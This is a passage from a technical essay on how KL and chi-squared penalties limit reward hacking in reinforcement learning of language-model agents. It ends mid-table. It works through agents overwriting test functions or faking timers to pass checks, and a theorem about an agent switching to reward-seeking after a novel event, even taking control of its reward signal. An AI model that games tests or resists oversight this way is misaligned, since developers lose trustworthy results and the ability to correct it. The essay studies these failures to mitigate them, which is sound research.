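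The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is largest when the divergence from $\pi^*$ is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole agent trajectories. The flaky test matters again in that setting, because tilting whole trajectories can mean making lucky replies from the test more common, but training can change only the agent's own probabilities.

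Now apply the formula to a task that the model cannot solve honestly, where an exploit earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The odds of exploiting at the optimum are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{1/\beta}.$$

With $q = 0.0009$, the odds are even when $1/\beta = \ln(0.9991/0.0009) \approx 7.0$, so at $\beta \approx 0.14$. The change around that point is abrupt:

| $\beta$ | Exploit rate at the optimum |
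|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 12% |
| 0.14 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 95% |

The threshold is not much lower for a much rarer exploit. It is 0.07 when $q$ is one in a million and 0.036 when $q$ is one in a trillion. In the settings of Wong and colleagues, the reward gap is 3 and $\beta$ is 0.001, far below these thresholds. The formula then multiplies the odds of the exploit by $e^{3000}$, so the exploit would have to start out rarer than one in $10^{1300}$ to remain the less likely outcome.

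A large $\beta$ suppresses the exploit, but it suppresses an equally rare honest solution just as much. If the reference policy solves a hard task in 0.09% of runs and there is no loophole, the best policy at $\beta = 0.5$ still solves it less than 1% of the time. A system trained this way would avoid the exploit but learn almost nothing on its hardest tasks.

### Honest solutions and exploits with the same reward

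The penalty looks much better on tasks that the reference policy can sometimes solve. Tang and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio is the same for every output to a given prompt. Two outputs with equal rewards therefore have equal log-ratios, so their relative odds are the same as in the reference policy.

Two example tasks have the same loophole and $\beta = 0.1$. The reference policy exploits it in 0.09% of runs on both tasks. It solves the first task honestly in 20% of runs and the second in 0.001%.

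| | Honest solution | Exploit | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task, reference policy | 20% | 0.09% | 79.9% |
| First task, optimum | 99.5% | 0.45% | 0.02% |
| Second task, reference policy | 0.001% | 0.09% | 99.9% |
| Second task, optimum | 1.0% | 94.2% | 4.7% |

On the first task, honest solutions outnumber exploits by 222 to 1 both before and after training. On the second task, exploits outnumber honest solutions by 90 to 1, and training doesn't change that ratio either. Lowering $\beta$ further barely changes the first task's exploit rate, which levels off at 0.45% as $\beta$ approaches zero.

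Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the tilted policy using Bayesian inference, which updates a probability distribution (the prior) on evidence to get a new one (the posterior). In their interpretation, the reference policy is the prior, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence and the tilted policy is the posterior. They shift the rewards so that none is above zero, which makes the evidence a proper probability. A passing run then gets a weight of 1 and a failing run a weight of $e^{-1/\beta}$, which is nearly zero when $\beta$ is small.

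With a small $\beta$, the optimal policy's runs are distributed like the reference policy's runs that pass the tests. If the task is easy, the agent probably solved it in such a run, but if the task is nearly impossible, the pass is strong evidence that the agent cheated.

In their Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. If an honest solution and an exploit tie for the highest score, both are equally good under this objective. In theory, any penalty above zero makes the best policy favour whichever of the two the reference policy produces more often.

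Developers do not always want the reference policy to decide between outputs with equal reward. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training image generators, derives the same formula for the odds and treats it as a defect. If two images earn the same reward and the reference rarely produces one of them, the optimal policy will rarely produce it either, so the paper's method updates the reference periodically. The complaint is reasonable when the rare image is worth discovering, but keeping rare outputs rare is the reason to use the penalty against exploits.

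Some evidence from Wong and colleagues fits the division between solvable and unsolvable tasks. On their standard problems, of which the model initially solved 20%, it learned to exploit the loophole in all ten unmonitored runs. On an easier set, of which it initially solved 49%, it did so in six of ten. Across monitored and unmonitored runs together, exploits also took hold about 70 steps later on the easier set. They suggest that when the model produces more correct answers, training can reinforce those instead. But the optimum would keep exploits rare on every problem the model can solve, whereas in their runs the exploit, once learned, spread beyond the hard problems.

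### When training falls short of the optimum

The first version of the experiment shows this spread most clearly. On a problem the model can already solve, replacing the test function adds no reward, so the optimal policy would replace it about as rarely as the reference policy does. Yet 14% of the trained models' answers solved the problem and replaced the function, while at most 7% solved it and left the function alone. The models had apparently learned a general habit of writing their own `run_tests()`. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a single network handles them all, and what it learns on a hard problem carries over to an easy one.

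The tilted policy also has a kind of hindsight that real models lack. On the first task in the table, it goes from 20% honest solutions to 99.5% by raising the probability of exactly those answers that turn out to be right. A real model often cannot tell which of its answers are right, so training may improve its success rate only slowly. An exploit works nearly every time. Suppose that honest attempts succeed at a fixed rate $a$, and the policy can choose only how often to exploit. Maximising $p + (1-p)\,a - \beta\,d(p,q)$ gives

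$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{(1-a)/\beta}.$$

For the first task, with $a = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exploit rate is 73% instead of 0.45%. Real training lies between these two cases, since models get better at solving problems. In the experiments of Wong and colleagues, the model was solving about 35% of problems when exploits started to become common. At that success rate, with a reward of 3 for passing, exploiting becomes the more common choice once $\beta$ falls below about 0.28, and they used a $\beta$ of 0.001.

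Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from training a policy to match it. Training can fail even when the target is sound, because the network may be unable to represent the target or the algorithm may push the policy toward a different distribution. In a small simulation, Tang and colleagues trained a KL-regularized policy on samples from the reference policy instead of the current one, and it did not converge to the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of the risks of systems trained to predict text, notes that the Bayesian reading describes where training ends up if it converges, but that in practice an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training at a chosen divergence.

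Even at the optimum, the protection on solvable tasks requires the exploit and the honest solution to earn exactly the same reward. Their rewards are equal in the LeetCode experiments, which include no bonus for short answers. Many real rewards have extra terms for speed, length or style, and a fake test function is quick to write. To overcome odds of 222 to 1, an exploit needs a reward advantage of $\beta\ln 222$. That is 0.54 points when $\beta$ is 0.1, which few bonuses would reach, but only 0.0054 points when $\beta$ is 0.001.

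## States reached and extreme rewards, where KL penalises too little

Measuring how many nats an exploit requires is useful only if a policy within a few nats of the reference also behaves much like it. This condition can fail in two ways. Small changes to each action can lead an agent into situations that the reference policy rarely meets, and a very rare action can earn so much reward that it dominates the average. Chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from the reference, helps with both problems, but when an agent is graded by tests, it protects against exploits less than its guarantees suggest.

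### Over-optimisation measured against KL

The habit of plotting reward against KL divergence owes much to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human judges and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models against those, and tracked the gold reward as each policy moved away from its starting point. It rose at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves for reinforcement learning fit

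$$R = d\,(a - b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the smaller reward model and on how much data it had. By this formula, the whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods that learn from preferences without training a reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) explain the square root in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove that if the true reward is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, no policy within $K$ nats of the reference can raise the average true reward by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. They also show that the gain has a second limit, which grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. Diverging further than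 the data can support therefore brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL coefficient. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. They caution against using KL to compare different training methods, because a policy can drift a long way without any effect on reward, while "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" can change its behaviour substantially within a small KL budget, as when an agent makes a single edit to a test file.

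### Small changes to actions, large changes to outcomes

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example in which a policy controls the insulin of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the proxy reward prioritises the cost of insulin. One policy trained on the proxy tends to give slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy would. Its action distribution (the probabilities it gives to different doses in a given situation) stays close to the reference's, but the small shortfalls add up, and the patient's glucose typically ends up far outside the healthy range.

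The occupancy measure captures this difference. It is the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits in its environment:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\;a_t=a\}\Big].$$

Here $s$ is a state, such as a glucose level, and $a$ is an action, such as a dose. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, gives later steps less weight, and $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. In the insulin example, the two policies have similar action distributions but very different occupancy measures.

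### A guarantee for the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in ordinary behaviour. In their definition, the proxy and the true reward must have a correlation $r$ above zero over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Write $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ for the changes in average reward from the reference policy to the trained one, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference. Their main theorem is

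$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}\Big), \qquad \chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\Big[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\Big] - 1.$$

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio, while KL averages its logarithm. The proof isolates the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward, which has variance $1-r^2$ under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from one occupancy measure to the other changes any quantity's average by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. For example, with a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.8 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25.

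The theorem also applies to the two coding tasks from the previous section if we treat a whole run as one action and give honest solutions a true reward of 1 and everything else 0. On the first task, the reference policy solves the problem honestly in 20% of runs and exploits the loophole in 0.09%. For a policy that always solves it honestly, the theorem guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 1.85 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 2. For a policy that always exploits, the bound is −0.50, almost exactly the actual loss in true reward. Both policies earn the same proxy reward, but the bound ranks the honest one higher.

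On the second task, the reference solves the problem honestly in only 0.001% of runs. A policy that produces only the kinds of run that pass under the reference, in the same proportions, exploits the loophole in 98.9% of runs and solves the problem honestly in 1.1%. Its true reward is higher than the reference's, as the theorem guarantees, because it solves the problem honestly more often. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as falling below the reference policy's true reward, so by their definition this policy is not hacking, though most developers would say it is. Developers could count tampering as worse than failure, but if the penalty is even a fiftieth of the value of an honest solution, the proxy is no longer positively correlated with the true reward on this task, and the theorem does not apply.

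### Why a penalty on actions gives no such guarantee

In an appendix, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The result covers KL, chi-squared and a wide family of related divergences, scaled by any increasing function. For each of these penalties, they construct an environment where some policy raises the penalised proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

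A simplified version has a good state and a bad state, and an agent that enters the bad state never leaves. The true reward is 1 at each step in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and the proxy reverses the signs. (The full construction adds states where the two rewards agree, which makes the rewards correlated overall.) Suppose the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.999$. The reference policy moves from the good state to the bad one with probability 0.1% per step, and the trained policy doubles this to 0.2%. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions in the good state is only 0.0004 nats, but the discounted share of time in the bad state rises from a half to two-thirds.

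By the chain rule, the divergences at individual actions add up to the trajectory KL, so a penalty on their sum would account for any change in the states reached. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise a discounted average per step, which is about 0.00013 nats here. If $\gamma$ moves closer to 1 and the transition probabilities shrink to match, this average approaches zero while the shares of time hardly change. The discounted sum stays at about 0.13 nats, more than the 0.06 nats that the shift between states requires.

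In their environment, rewards also arrive at every step, so averaging over steps does not shrink them. A coding agent's reward arrives once, at the end, so a penalty on the average KL per step does less to discourage a single decisive edit as the run gets longer.

### Results in five environments

Occupancy measures are hard to compute directly. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish states and actions of the trained policy from those of the reference, and use its output as an estimate of the log-ratio. Besides the insulin task, they tested the following settings:

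- In a traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed, and a car can exploit it by stopping on the on-ramp so that highway traffic never has to slow down.
- In a pandemic simulation, the policy chooses the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- In a gridworld, a small grid of cells that an agent moves through, the task is to water tomatoes, and standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered.
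- In a chat task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one provides the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the figures for insulin and traffic are in thousands.

| Task | No penalty | Reference policy | KL over actions | KL over occupancy | Chi-squared over occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
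| Insulin | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chat | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

In the insulin task, KL over actions prevented the collapse but allowed no improvement on the reference policy. Switching to occupancy measures produced nearly all of the later gain, and then replacing KL with chi-squared added only 1.3. In the tomato task, by contrast, most of the gain came from chi-squared. In the traffic task, KL over actions already achieved most of the possible improvement. The best pandemic score, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on states but not actions.

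Each figure is for the coefficient that gave the best true reward. Developers do not observe the true reward, so they could not choose the coefficient this way, and the width of the range of good coefficients also matters. For insulin, KL over occupancy improved on the reference policy at three of the fourteen strengths tested. It did much worse than the reference at the strongest settings.

### What counts as a state for a language-model agent

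In single-reply chat, the two kinds of penalty are the same because the prompt is the only state, the reply is the only action, and training does not change which prompts arrive. The chat row therefore repeats a figure. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the KL versions also agree when each token counts as a separate action, because the state is then all the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. They expect the two penalties to differ when training covers long conversations and tool use.

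KL over state occupancy differs from the discounted sum of KL over actions only if more than one transcript can lead to the same state, as can happen when the state is the contents of the agent's disk. If the state is the full transcript, including every tool result, only one history leads to each state, and the two quantities are equal even if the tools behave randomly.

Merging transcripts into broader states can only reduce the KL divergence, but it excludes changes that do not matter from the penalty. Suppose the only state recorded for the leap-year agent is whether the test file has changed by the end of the run. A new debugging style then adds nothing to the divergence. If the agent tampers in half of all runs and the reference policy tampers in 0.3%, the divergence is 2.21 nats, the minimum for that change. Developers could use a large coefficient without slowing the rest of the agent's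 learning.

But developers who know that the test file matters could simply make it read-only. Recording the whole disk would require less foresight, but nearly every run leaves the disk in a different state. The discriminator would have to learn which differences matter from reference runs that rarely include tampering. The language models in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments wrote single replies, so the experiments don't address this problem.

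### When no penalty strength works

Occupancy penalties can also fail when a good policy is itself far from the reference. Suppose a good policy earns 2 points more proxy reward than the reference at a divergence of 1, and an exploiting policy earns 10 points more at a divergence of 3. After the penalty, the good policy scores higher than the reference only if the coefficient is below 2, and higher than the exploiting policy only if the coefficient is above 4, so no coefficient makes the good policy the best of the three.

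In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski looked for this problem in four gridworlds. In each, they trained a safe reference policy where the exploit was unavailable, an exploiting policy on the proxy reward, and a good policy on the true reward. They then checked whether any regularization coefficient would rank the good policy above the other two. With one method of converting the agents' learned values into action probabilities, no coefficient did so in any of ten training runs in three of the gridworlds, whether the penalty was KL or the square root of chi-squared. In the fourth gridworld, some coefficient worked in every run. With another method, the share of runs where some coefficient worked ranged from 0 to 60%.

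Opryshko and colleagues were comparing the penalty with their own rival method, and they ranked fixed policies without training any under the penalty, so training might have found a better compromise. One of their gridworlds was the tomato task, where Laidlaw and colleagues had good results. The choice of reference probably explains part of the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues made their reference by training a policy on the true reward and then adding 10% random actions, so it was already close to a good policy. A model starting reinforcement learning on hard coding tasks is much further from one.

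### Chi-squared and KL for the same exploit

For a policy that always commits an exploit the reference commits with probability $q$, the minimum chi-squared divergence is $1/q - 1$, compared with $\ln(1/q)$ for KL. The two measures are similar for modest changes and very different for rare events:

| Change in how often an event occurs | Minimum KL | Minimum chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 40% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
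| From 0.09% to 93% | 6.3 | 960 |
| From one in a million to 10% | 1.1 | 10,000 |

The second row is the LeetCode model that learned to overwrite its tests. The difference also changes the best policy under the penalty. On a task with no honest solution, where the exploit earns 1, maximising $p - \beta\chi^2$ gives

$$p = q + \frac{q(1-q)}{2\beta}$$

until $p$ reaches 1. The exploit rate rises in proportion to $1/\beta$, whereas under KL the odds rise exponentially.

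| $\beta$ | KL, $q$ = 0.09% | Chi-squared, $q$ = 0.09% | KL, $q$ = 1 in a million | Chi-squared, $q$ = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.0006% |
| 0.01 | Nearly 100% | 5% | Nearly 100% | 0.005% |
| 0.001 | Nearly 100% | 45% | Nearly 100% | 0.05% |

At a coefficient of 0.001, a KL penalty has almost no effect on an exploit that the reference policy produces once in a million runs, while a chi-squared penalty keeps it below one run in a thousand. Both penalties suppress an equally rare honest solution as strongly as the exploit, and on the second coding task chi-squared would still leave 90 exploits for every honest solution.

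*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) recommends chi-squared for a different reason. The paper studies training on a fixed set of human preferences between pairs of replies from the reference policy. A reward learned from these preferences is unreliable for replies that the reference rarely produces. How much data a policy needs depends on its coverage coefficient, the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over its own replies, which is one plus the chi-squared divergence. A policy that always gives a reply the reference gives one time in a thousand has a coefficient of 1,000, and KL grows too slowly to reflect this. Huang and colleagues' method adds a chi-squared penalty by changing one line of a standard algorithm. They prove that it can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly.

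That guarantee covers errors that come from too little data. A test script that accepts a tampered file will keep accepting it no matter how many runs the developers collect.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the chi-squared and KL penalties on a language model in a chat experiment. The two scored similarly at their best coefficients, with 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL. But chi-squared improved on the reference policy at five neighbouring coefficients, covering a hundredfold range, while KL did so at only two. One of the five runs at the best KL coefficient also collapsed; another model preferred its replies to the reference policy's only 12% of the time. Even so, Laidlaw (2025) says in the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* that the usual KL penalty "seems to work okay" for learned rewards.

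Some of the apparent advantage of chi-squared over KL may come from how the experiment computed KL. The experiment put the K3 estimator of KL in the loss, and the gradient of that term does little to stop rare outputs from becoming common. The chi-squared term, differentiated in the same way, still strongly penalises such outputs.

### Rare and enormous rewards

So far, the exploit has earned no more than an honest solution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask what happens when errors in the reward can be very large. They treat the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error, and the answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

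$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

The normal distribution is light-tailed. Power laws, which describe city sizes and large movements in share prices, are heavy-tailed.

For example, suppose that the reward under the reference policy exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for $x$ of 1 or more. Its average is 1.5. A trained policy makes rewards above some threshold more common and otherwise keeps the reference's distribution:

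| Threshold | Chance under reference | Chance under trained policy | New average reward | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 | $10^4$ |
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 | $10^5$ |
| 10,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.02 | $10^6$ |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 | $10^8$ |

The average reward rises elevenfold in every row, while the KL divergence falls towards zero. The policy in the last row differs from the reference in one run out of 100,000. If the reward were normally distributed with the same spread, a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise the average by at most about 0.02.

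Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an average reward above any chosen level and a KL divergence from the reference below any chosen level. If the extreme rewards come from errors, such a policy is no more useful than the reference. Much the same happens if a developer, instead of penalising KL, keeps only the outputs that score above a very high threshold.

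In the table, chi-squared instead rises from row to row. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, a policy can raise its average reward by at most the standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so a small chi-squared divergence rules out a large gain. This protection requires a finite standard deviation. If the chance of exceeding $x$ were $1/x^{1.5}$, the standard deviation would be infinite, and the chi-squared divergence would also fall towards zero. As Kwa and colleagues point out, applying KL to occupancy measures would not help, because the weakness is in the logarithm.

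They also prove that if utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the true utility of the best policy under the KL penalty grows without limit as $\beta$ falls. For example, if both are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 for utility and 2 for error, the best policy raises average utility by $1/\beta$ and average error by $4/\beta$. Only a fifth of the apparent gain is real, and this fraction is the same at every value of $\beta$.

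To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models. The scores looked roughly normal for ordinary chat replies, but one test on random token strings was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, and the best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Using that sequence in 1% of replies would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, because it is so improbable, and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search therefore found no way to get a huge reward with little KL divergence, although it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

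Light tails are not enough to stop the true reward from falling, because Gao and colleagues saw it fall with further optimisation in what was probably a light-tailed setting. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happened because error and utility were not independent. In their example, the error is large only for answers of middling quality and zero for very good and very bad ones, so selecting for extreme scores selects middling answers. The dependence is even clearer when an agent can tamper with its tests, since a false pass occurs only when the agent has not done the task.

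### Rewards with a ceiling and rewards without one

When a test suite gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur in its pure form. No single run can earn more than 1, so a policy can raise its average reward by 0.5 only if it changes the result of at least half its runs. For any reward between 0 and 1, a policy within $K$ nats of the reference can gain at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, which is about 0.012 at 0.0003 nats. The LeetCode model's exploits needed at least 6.3 nats because they had to become common to raise the average reward much.

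When rewards are open-ended, an exploit can raise the average reward a lot with very little KL divergence. Suppose the coding agent's reward is the measured speedup of the program it edits. Legitimate rewrites make the program two or five times faster, but an edit that stops the timer early makes it appear a million times faster. If the reference policy makes that edit once in a billion runs, a policy that makes it once in 10,000 runs adds 100 points to its average reward at a divergence of 0.001 nats. This reward has a maximum, so its distribution is not strictly heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues note that a reward can be heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it takes large enough values.

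Training under a KL penalty would probably go on to make such a rare exploit frequent. Using the edit in every run adds about 21 nats of divergence, and at any ordinary coefficient the resulting penalty is negligible against a million points of reward. Kwa and colleagues expect that reward and divergence would usually rise together. They consider the rare version more likely when developers hold the divergence to a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the average reward is large, a policy can raise it further within the target by making its exploits more extreme, and it loses little reward if its ordinary work deteriorates. A low KL reading would then be poor evidence that the agent behaves like the reference policy.

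GRPO limits the effect of extreme rewards in a single update by dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group of sixteen trajectories where fifteen earn the same score, the outlier's advantage is 3.9 whether it earned ten points more than the others or a million more. But when one trajectory earns a million times the typical reward, others in the group that earn two and five times the typical reward get nearly the same advantage.

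Developers can also cap the reward. For program speed, capping it at a hundredfold improvement would probably do little harm. For some tasks, though, the reward needs to reflect extreme outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where real profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If developers clip its reward to a fixed range, the agent gets the same reward for a loss that just reaches the limit as for one that ruins its owner, so it has no incentive to prefer the smaller loss.

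## How an agent can switch to a simple bad behaviour within a KL limit

Developers who want an agent to do only what trusted people would do can only penalise it for drifting from a model that imitates those people, and that model gives some probability to things the people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a capable agent can exploit this. Their main theorem describes an agent that behaves normally until something new happens and then switches to pursuing reward. The KL divergence this switch requires does not depend on how safe the people were. They also trained a language-model agent that made a similar but harmless switch.

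### Close to the imitator, far from the person

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a trained policy can be close to an imitator, and the imitator close to a trusted person, while the policy is far from the person. Cohen and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose the person never produces heads, while the imitator and the trained policy each produce heads 1% of the time. The divergence from the person to the imitator is $\ln(1/0.99)$, about 0.01 nats, and the divergence from the trained policy to the imitator is zero. But the divergence from the trained policy to the person is infinite, because the policy sometimes produces heads and the person never does.

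Training a model to predict human actions reduces the KL divergence from the person to the imitator, which is an average over the actions the person takes. This divergence barely increases if the imitator gives 1% probability to an action the person never takes. The KL penalty limits a different divergence, from the trained policy to the imitator. Both divergences can be small while the policy does things that no person would do.

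### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

The theorem is about an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a prediction method Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The method considers every program that could have produced the data. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs start with more weight, and the weights then shift toward programs that predicted the data well. The forecast is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. No computer can carry out the method in full, but it is a standard model of very careful and open-minded reasoning.

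Suppose such an imitator has learned from programmers' work through 2029, and let A be any program that predicts how programmers fix bugs. Program B copies A until a bug report is dated 2030 or later, and from then on it predicts whichever actions would earn the most reward. Both programs fit every record from before 2030 equally well, so B has less weight than A only because it is longer. If B is $\Delta$ bits longer, it has $2^{-\Delta}$ times A's weight, and that ratio still holds when the first report from 2030 arrives.

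The same change can be made to every program in the mixture, so the modified programs together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. Write $\xi$ for the imitator and $\pi^*$ for the reward-seeking policy. For any sequence of actions after the event,

$$\xi(\text{actions}) \;\ge\; 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(\text{actions}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\xi) \;\le\; \Delta\ln 2 .$$

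Twenty extra bits therefore cost at most 13.9 nats. (The printed theorem divides by $\ln 2$ instead of multiplying, which is a looser bound than its proof supports.) The extra length has four parts:

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d .$$

$K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $x$. $K(U)$ is the length for the reward, which is short if the agent just adds up the rewards it receives, and $K(E)$ is the length for recognising the event. The third term is for the threshold at which the search for a rewarding policy stops. This threshold is the product of a target value $v$ and the probability that the imitator gave to the history $h$. Any $v$ below the best achievable value will do, so it can usually be chosen to make the product a round number with a short description. The constant $d$ covers the remaining code, which Cohen and colleagues describe as a search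 tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements.

### Why the agent pays only once

The bound on the KL divergence added by switching does not grow with the number of actions that follow the switch. Each reward-seeking action is evidence for the modified programs, so the imitator soon gives further such actions a higher probability. For example, suppose the modified programs start with a total weight of one in a million and predict each of these actions with certainty, while all the other programs give each action a probability of one in a thousand. The modified programs then hold about half the weight after two actions and about 99.9% after three.

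| Action after the event | Weight of the modified programs beforehand | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0001% | 6.91 |
| Second | 0.1% | 6.22 |
| Third | 50% | 0.69 |
| Fourth | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The total KL divergence is 13.8 nats, or $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, and almost all of it comes from the first two actions. From the fifth action onward, the agent can continue indefinitely while adding almost nothing to the total.

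The agent adds no KL divergence while it copies the imitator, so it can wait for a suitable event without using up any of a fixed KL limit. This works only if it loses little reward by waiting. The theorem is cause for concern only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues assume that it is, because an agent might secure such reward by taking control of its own reward signal and stopping people from interfering.

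The bound is more worrying the shorter the program can be. A hundred characters of ordinary code take up 800 bits, which corresponds to a KL divergence of up to 555 nats, far above a cap of 10 or 20 nats on a whole run. But a limit of 0.001 nats per token allows 555 nats after 555,000 tokens. The theorem is therefore more relevant to agents that run for a very long time than to those with a small fixed limit on total KL divergence. It also gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence needed, and a particular simple behaviour may need much less.

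### Why more data helps so slowly

The more human data an imitator has seen, the more complicated an event has to be to be new to it. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life. But they prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

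The proof uses the arrival of step number $T$ as the event, which is always unprecedented, and some large numbers have very short descriptions. For instance, there is a power of two between any step and double that step, and it can be specified by its exponent alone. After a trillion steps, the next power of two is $2^{40}$. After a trillion trillion steps, it is $2^{80}$, and the exponent takes one more bit to write. Squaring the amount of data therefore adds about 0.7 nats to the KL divergence needed for this switch.

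A language model does not count all the text it has read, so a real agent is unlikely to use this trigger. Cohen and colleagues offer a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues used a version of Mixtral, an open language model from Mistral, without reinforcement learning as the reference policy. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the same Mixtral model wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive it was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

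The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty. Once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. The formula for the tilted policy predicts this abrupt threshold. The researchers therefore built a hard limit into the agent, which received a total of 10 or 20 nats per episode and learned how much of the remainder to use on each token.

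They ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others and they considered it insufficiently optimised.

The 20-nat agents learned to leave the teacher's lines empty. The student then tended to reply with nothing, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Because the agent earned a reward for every reply, many empty exchanges earned more in total than a few cheerful ones. The agents also changed from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the episode. Both changes added KL divergence almost entirely at the start, after which Mixtral also assigned high probability to the pattern continuing. With a limit of 10 nats, the agents could not change the spacing and achieved silence only some of the time, but they used nearly all 10 nats to do so.

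GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it favoured the first in each pair, with a margin of error of at most about five percentage points.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
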